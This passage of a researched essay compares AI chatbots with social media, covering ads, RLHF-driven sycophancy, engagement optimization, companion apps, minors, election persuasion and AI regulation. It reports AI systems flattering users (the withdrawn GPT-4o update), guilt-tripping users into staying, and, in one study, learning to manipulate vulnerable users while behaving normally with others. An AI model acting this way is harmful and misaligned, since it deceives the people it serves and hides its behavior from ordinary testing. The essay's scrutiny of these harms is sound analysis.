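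Anthropic has refused to put ads in its chatbot. The company argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept apart from the answers would give it a reason to maximize how long people use the chatbot and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that ad incentives tend to expand once a company builds revenue targets around them. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has used the refusal in its marketing, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. It has also left open the possibility of allowing ads later. Its argument about incentives is still sound, and OpenAI's rules only partly answer it. Keeping ads out of the answers addresses the worry, raised in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model*, that training a model to earn ad revenue might put profit before accuracy. But more conversations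 would still give OpenAI more places to put ads.

In October 2026, OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), from the same month, described how a language model works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation before an auction decides which ad appears. OpenAI wrote in March, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that the pilot had not affected consumer trust, but this was less than two months after launch and was based on OpenAI's own measures.

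### Surveillance capitalism and five shared features

Some scholars of AI ethics expected this because they never considered generative AI a "second contact." Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, coined the term surveillance capitalism for business models that profit from collecting personal data to predict and steer behavior. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said at a technology conference in 2023 that AI is a surveillance technology that entrenches and expands this model. Whittaker had argued in a 2021 essay, *The Steep Cost of Capture*, that the AI boom of the 2010s owed less to new ideas than to the data and computing power that a few large companies had amassed. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, focused its 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, on the same concentration of data and computing power.

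This account fits Google and Meta very well, since they paid for their AI research with advertising. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because both trained their first models mostly on text from the internet rather than records of users' behavior, and both get most of their income from subscriptions and business customers. But ads in ChatGPT make the account look more plausible than it did in 2023.

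Chatbots may also yield better personal data than feeds, according to Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). A social media company has to infer from someone's interest in dog pictures that they might need a vet, whereas people tell chatbots about their illnesses and secrets directly. Belli adds that outsiders can study a feed by collecting what it shows to public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Researchers may therefore find it even harder to detect harm from chatbots than from social media.

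The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the most systematic comparison in Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), which argues that AI shares five features that made social media harmful: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They predicted that AI companies would face pressure to put ads into conversations, two years before OpenAI did so. They feared that users could not tell a good recommendation from a paid one, which OpenAI's labels are meant to prevent. On surveillance, Google has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may personalize ads with information people share through its Personal Intelligence feature, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026). It does not use the contents of Gmail or Photos for this by default.

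The comparison with social media is weaker for virality, because a chatbot's answer goes to one person and nobody else sees it unless that person posts it. Schneier and Sanders mostly describe AI flooding existing platforms with falsehoods and fake accounts, which worsens social media without making chatbots more like it.

AI products can also lock users in, but in a different way. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but they would stay with an AI assistant because it has learned their habits and history, or because they have come to think of it as a friend. Schneier and Sanders note that data portability rules, which let users take their data to a competitor, could make it easier to leave an assistant that has learned their habits and history. A user can also leave an assistant without losing touch with anyone, so the trap that Haidt describes for teenagers on Instagram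 has no close equivalent. No developer has a monopoly, as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies still compete hard. This is good for prices but also keeps up the pressure to release quickly. Sanders and Schneier returned to the comparison with social media in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025) and still supported it.

### How a chatbot learns to please

A chatbot has no feed to rank, but its developers can still train it, on purpose or by accident, to say what keeps people coming back. The usual procedure has four steps:

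1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt.
2. People mark which reply they prefer, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. It gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
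4. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

If people rate agreeable replies slightly above honest ones, the reward model learns this preference and the chatbot becomes sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In a 2026 study in Science, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

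The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update unintentionally made the model praise poor ideas, validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest reply two points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply three points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by one point. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by half a point.

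OpenAI also said that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that the numbers looked good and users in a trial liked it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that these users had also been more likely to come back each day. Releasing the update despite the testers' doubts looks a lot like what social media companies did when they trusted a measure of what users would respond to over the judgment of people who thought something was wrong. However, OpenAI reversed the update within days and published an account of what had happened.

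OpenAI's general reply is that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, a promise it repeated when it announced the ads. This is probably true, but the promise does not cover how often people return. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. People can also return to a product because it is habit-forming. The Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT set staff a target of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

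Some companies have openly optimized for engagement. In 2023, researchers at Chai, which makes companion chatbots, described training a reward model on signs that users would keep talking. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. There is also some evidence that training on user feedback could cause harms that average results don't reveal. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate them and behave normally with everyone else. Models may have more difficulty identifying vulnerable users in real life, but ordinary testing would easily miss this kind of failure.

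### Companions and minors

The "race to intimacy" that Raskin predicted is easiest to see in AI companions. Estimates of how many teenagers use them depend on how "companion" is defined. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for children, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, but its definition could include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships. In a Pew Research Center survey published in early 2026, 12% of teenagers said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Either figure amounts to millions of people, though most of them mainly use chatbots for homework and information.

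Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps in 2025. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something, or used another tactic to prolong the conversation. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellness, never used these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

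It is less clear whether companions make people worse off. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice modes, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The assigned type of use made little consistent difference. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using a chatbot at all.

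A larger set of trials came closer to testing the race to intimacy. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to different versions. They reported in December 2025 that, over a month, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them and more interested in future AI companionship. A month of heavy use had no discernible benefit for mental or social health. Dependence is often described as wanting something more while liking it less, and critics describe people's use of social media feeds the same way.

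Other experiments have found benefits. In earlier studies, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos, at least in the short term. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth found that Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression by about half, a much bigger improvement than in a waiting-list group. Therabot's developers had no reason to maximize use, and clinicians monitored the conversations. The product and the company's aims seem to matter more than whether someone is confiding in a machine.

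All these experiments were on adults, but the public argument is mostly about children and began with individual deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. Her complaint alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that it had engaged him in sexual conversations and urged him to "come home" to it just before he died. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT at first helped him with his homework, then became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed ways to end his life. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that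 ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times.

If the allegations are accurate, these products failed badly, but individual cases do not show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so a product with that many users would have many such conversations even if it had no effect on anyone. Some users may also have decided against suicide because of these conversations. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need to compare suicide rates among people with more and less access to chatbots, as the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges did for depression.

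### The talk's forecasts

In 2023 Raskin said that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that candidates would become figureheads and whoever had the most computing power would win. This did not happen in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 deepfakes that Wired had collected from that year's election campaigns around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and included satire and candidates' translations of their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive half without AI at modest cost. They concluded that misinformation is limited more by demand than by supply, which counts against Haidt and Schmidt's prediction of a flood of garbage. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found only 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or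 deepfakes in the 2024 UK general election. It also found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of that year's US presidential election, though it warned that data were scarce and that deepfakes were damaging trust in genuine material.

Persuasion by chatbots may be a bigger concern than fake videos. In experiments published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had American voters talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the typical effect of campaign ads in earlier elections. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. In a study published in Science the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its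 effect by up to 51%, mainly by getting it to make more factual claims, and the more persuasive models were also less accurate.

These effects are large for politics, but the researchers had recruited people to talk with a chatbot, which a campaign can't easily do with undecided voters. The companies that run popular chatbots can already reach those voters. In an AP-NORC poll before the US midterms of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot measure, or planned to. The failures NPR reported that month were mundane and different from what Raskin forecast, though still a real problem for voters. In a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots, 14% of answers given in October about how and where to vote were wrong or out of date.

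The talk's forecast of automated hacking has been much more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, working unaided, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. This danger has no close precedent in social media.

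## Whether early regulation is the right lesson

A government that regulates a technology early has to act before anyone knows much about its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this the central problem of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can say what needs to change until the harm is plain. By then, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of the book's examples is leaded gasoline, which refiners and engine makers had built their products around.

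Harris and Raskin's word for what happened to social media, "entanglement", covers only the second half of the dilemma. Acting before AI becomes entangled too helps only if governments know what to do, and according to the first half, they usually don't. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. His book recommends making decisions that are easy to correct, which involves watching for errors, keeping alternatives available, and not depending on one system that is too hard to change. This advice applies to laws as much as to machines, since an early law may also be wrong.

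### How hard the harm was to undo

The best recent evidence on the third premise is Meta's settlement with 48 US states on 26 August 2026, which cut short a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) gives the main changes for users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
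- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- hidden "like" counts
- stronger age checks, with outside audits and targets for how often Meta may mistake a minor for an adult

Teenagers will still get a ranked feed and videos that play automatically unless they opt out. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, thought the section on age checks was reasonably good but objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. Josh Golin of the nonprofit Fairplay wanted the recommendation algorithms turned off by default.

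So governments can restrain an entangled product. A two-hour cap is stricter than anything Congress was likely to pass in 2010, and Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect about a year after its parliament approved it. But the settlement leaves the ranking system that Meta's business depends on mostly unchanged, and $1.8 billion a year is about 1% of the company's 2024 revenue. The settlement also came 14 years after Meta bought Instagram, too late for people whose teenage years fell in between. The harm was slow and costly to address, but that doesn't mean it was impossible to undo.

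### The case against early rules

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI and who sat on Meta's board, argued against early rules in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that every important new technology sets off a moral panic, and that AI was the latest to do so. In his account, sincere campaigners ("Baptists", as in the campaign for Prohibition) give cover to "bootleggers", companies that would profit from rules that keep out smaller competitors. He also disagreed with Harris about the lesson of social media. He argued that platforms began by restricting a few kinds of content that nearly everyone condemned, that the restrictions kept growing, and that early controls on what AI may say would grow in the same way.

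Recent reporting supports the point about bootleggers. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, reported that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some key products. But companies can also shape rules that come late, when they are usually richer and better connected. The point about panic is weaker, because past false alarms can't show whether the present one is false. Public health scientists correctly warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s.

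*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, whose survey analyses gave skeptics of social media harm their best-known statistic, describes how these panics repeat. Adults worry about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because research on the last technology left them little theory to use. Before they have useful results, adults begin worrying about a newer technology instead. In one of Orben's examples, a researcher in 1941 judged more than half of the children in a study to be severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio.

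Orben was criticizing slow science as much as needless fear, so this isn't simply a reason to stay calm. In 2025 Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in Science that research on digital harms can't keep up with the products, and that policymakers should sometimes act on less evidence.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, makes a narrower and better case. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic but accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for chatbot rules. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying measures that were already flawed for social media, such as age verification for everyone and outright bans. Ambrose's alternatives include an optional setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's,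 better parental controls, disclosure of paid content and rules for conversations about suicide.

Ambrose also opposes time limits, which suit AI less well than social media. A two-hour cap could interrupt a pupil's homework and still allow a ten-minute conversation about suicide. According to the Associated Press's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026), experts think the protections in the Meta settlement can't easily be carried over to AI. Ambrose's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is less convincing, given that OpenAI withdrew a model because it was sycophantic. Optional parental controls protect only the children whose parents turn them on.

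Belli instead concludes from Twitter and Facebook that outsiders need a legal right to inspect these products. The platforms gave researchers access for a time, but at their own discretion. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political ads in 2021, Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on its platforms, in 2024. AI companies now run most of their own safety tests and decide what counts as harmful behavior. Belli contrasts this with food, where the law defines "safe" and public authorities take samples.

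An audit requirement is a better answer to Collingridge than most calls for early regulation, because it doesn't depend on knowing the harm in advance. It would also reduce the ignorance that makes early rules go wrong. Belli's other proposal, strong privacy law, has a similar advantage, since it limits what a company can do with what people confide in it, whatever product it builds next. Neither would have guaranteed a safer Instagram, but legislators could have adopted both without first settling the argument between Haidt and Odgers, and researchers would now have much better data for settling it.

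### Europe's early start

The European Union was late to regulate social media. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, long after the platforms had settled on their business models, and the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. It moved early on AI, with the European Commission proposing the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" they create, and the AI Act puts a similar duty on developers of the most powerful AI models. The Digital Services Act also gives outside researchers a right to access platform data, which Belli helped put into practice, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Belli says the AI Act relies mainly on companies assessing themselves, though the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate models.

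The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act shows what early legislators can miss. It sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators had to add those rules during the negotiations. Other parts of the draft suited chatbots quite well, including a ban on certain manipulative techniques and a duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

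In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states accepted those dates in May 2026. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission had already decided in 2025 to drop a separate proposal on liability for AI. Supporters of the Act can say that Europe is correcting its rules, as Collingridge advised, but the delay also gives companies more time, which many of them had lobbied for.

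One of Europe's fastest actions against an AI companion relied on an older law, the GDPR, whose drafters did not have AI companions in mind. In February 2023, a month before Harris and Raskin gave their talk, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. It later fined the company €5 million. The case suggests that broad duties stay useful longer than rules written for a particular product, though it is only one example, and Belli concedes that surveillance capitalism has survived the GDPR.

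### Section 230 and the chatbot as author

The US Congress passed two important internet laws before Facebook existed, and both caused trouble later. One of them, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13. For services aimed at a general audience, it applies only if the company actually knows a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Béjar testified that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, according to ABC News.

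The other law is Section 230, from 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue whoever wrote it but not Facebook. The protection does not cover anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Whether it covers generative AI depends mostly on who creates a chatbot's answer.

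The company behind a chatbot arguably creates the chatbot's output, at least in part, because the chatbot composes sentences that nobody else wrote. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, take this view, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023. The lawyer Jess Miers and others disagree, arguing that a model rearranges other people's text in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine assembles the snippets under its links. Courts have often protected services that process other people's content without contributing to what makes it unlawful. This defense is plausible for a chatbot that summarizes a web page, but it is hard to see how it would work for a companion chatbot that tells a teenager it loves him.

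In June 2023 Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley introduced a short bill to remove the shield from claims involving generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

The early court rulings mostly avoided the question of whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, the defendants did not rely on Section 230. They argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same week as the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia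 judge rejected a radio host's suit over a false accusation that ChatGPT had invented, using ordinary defamation law without needing Section 230.

Judges have meanwhile narrowed social media companies' legal immunity. A federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations can count as its own speech. In the Oakland litigation, the court allowed design claims that do not depend on what users posted, such as claims about weak parental controls and age checks.

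As social media companies grew, they could claim immunity in almost any suit over users' content. AI companies can't be sure of the same protection, and families began suing them within two years of ChatGPT's launch. If the threat of damages makes companies careful, existing law already subjects AI companies to one kind of early regulation that social media companies escaped.

### The two timelines

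Meta introduced teen accounts on Instagram in 2024, 12 years after buying it. OpenAI introduced them on ChatGPT in August 2026, less than four years after launching it in November 2022. OpenAI's teen accounts come with a ban on romantic chats and on suggestions that the chatbot has feelings for the user. The Associated Press suggests that AI companies may be moving faster because social media has come under scrutiny. If so, the comparison with social media has already done some good.

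But ChatGPT also grew much faster, to 1.2 billion weekly users, while Instagram had around 2 billion monthly users when it introduced teen accounts. OpenAI was not nearly as early when measured by number of users instead of years.

State legislators have also moved quickly. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states for 2026. Many will never become law. In September, Pennsylvania's House passed safeguards for children using AI companions over a leading Republican's complaint that they were invasive, but the bill still needed the state Senate's approval (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026).

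Few of the rules cover engagement optimization. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a plan for handling talk of suicide and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. Washington State went further in 2026 and passed a law against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional attachment to a companion chatbot. A Michigan bill that covers engagement optimization, SB 760, has passed one chamber.

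### Congress and preemption

Several federal bills advanced in 2026:

- The KIDS Act passed the House by 267 to 117 on 29 June. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), it would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children online and parental controls for chatbots. States could keep stricter laws.
- The Kids Online Safety Act, the Senate's rival bill, would put a stronger "duty of care" on social media platforms. Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records its approval in committee, together with the next two bills and one on AI toys.
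- The CHATBOT Act would give parents control over how children use chatbots. It went to the full Senate with unanimous committee support, according to Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative chatbot design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from a privacy group that supports the bill, says the committee removed the right of individuals to sue.
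- A bill by Hawley would ban minors from companion chatbots altogether. The Miami Herald reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee backed it unanimously.

The Youth AI Privacy Act comes closest to addressing the business model that Harris and Raskin blamed, but without the right to sue, it would depend on officials for enforcement. The House bill has a similar weakness. The law professor Mary Graw Leary told a briefing that the bill could shield social media companies in court. If so, Congress would repeat the mistake of Section 230 in a law meant to make up for it.

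Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has been the harder fight. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to a defense bill, but Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) that this had apparently failed too. President Trump, who wants one federal standard, issued an executive order that December (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer.

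A later compromise, the Great American AI Act, is a bipartisan House draft from June. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. It would also require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The three-year limit is sensible because Congress would have to look at the rule again. But preemption would interrupt states' trials of different rules, which give Congress evidence about which ones work.

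The other compromise was a Senate draft that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported those terms in September, citing Reuters, before the negotiators had published a text.

Congress had still not passed a general AI law when Democrats won both chambers in November. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and proposed a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead them, wants mandatory independent evaluation of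 leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Any such law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so he can still demand preemption in return for signing.
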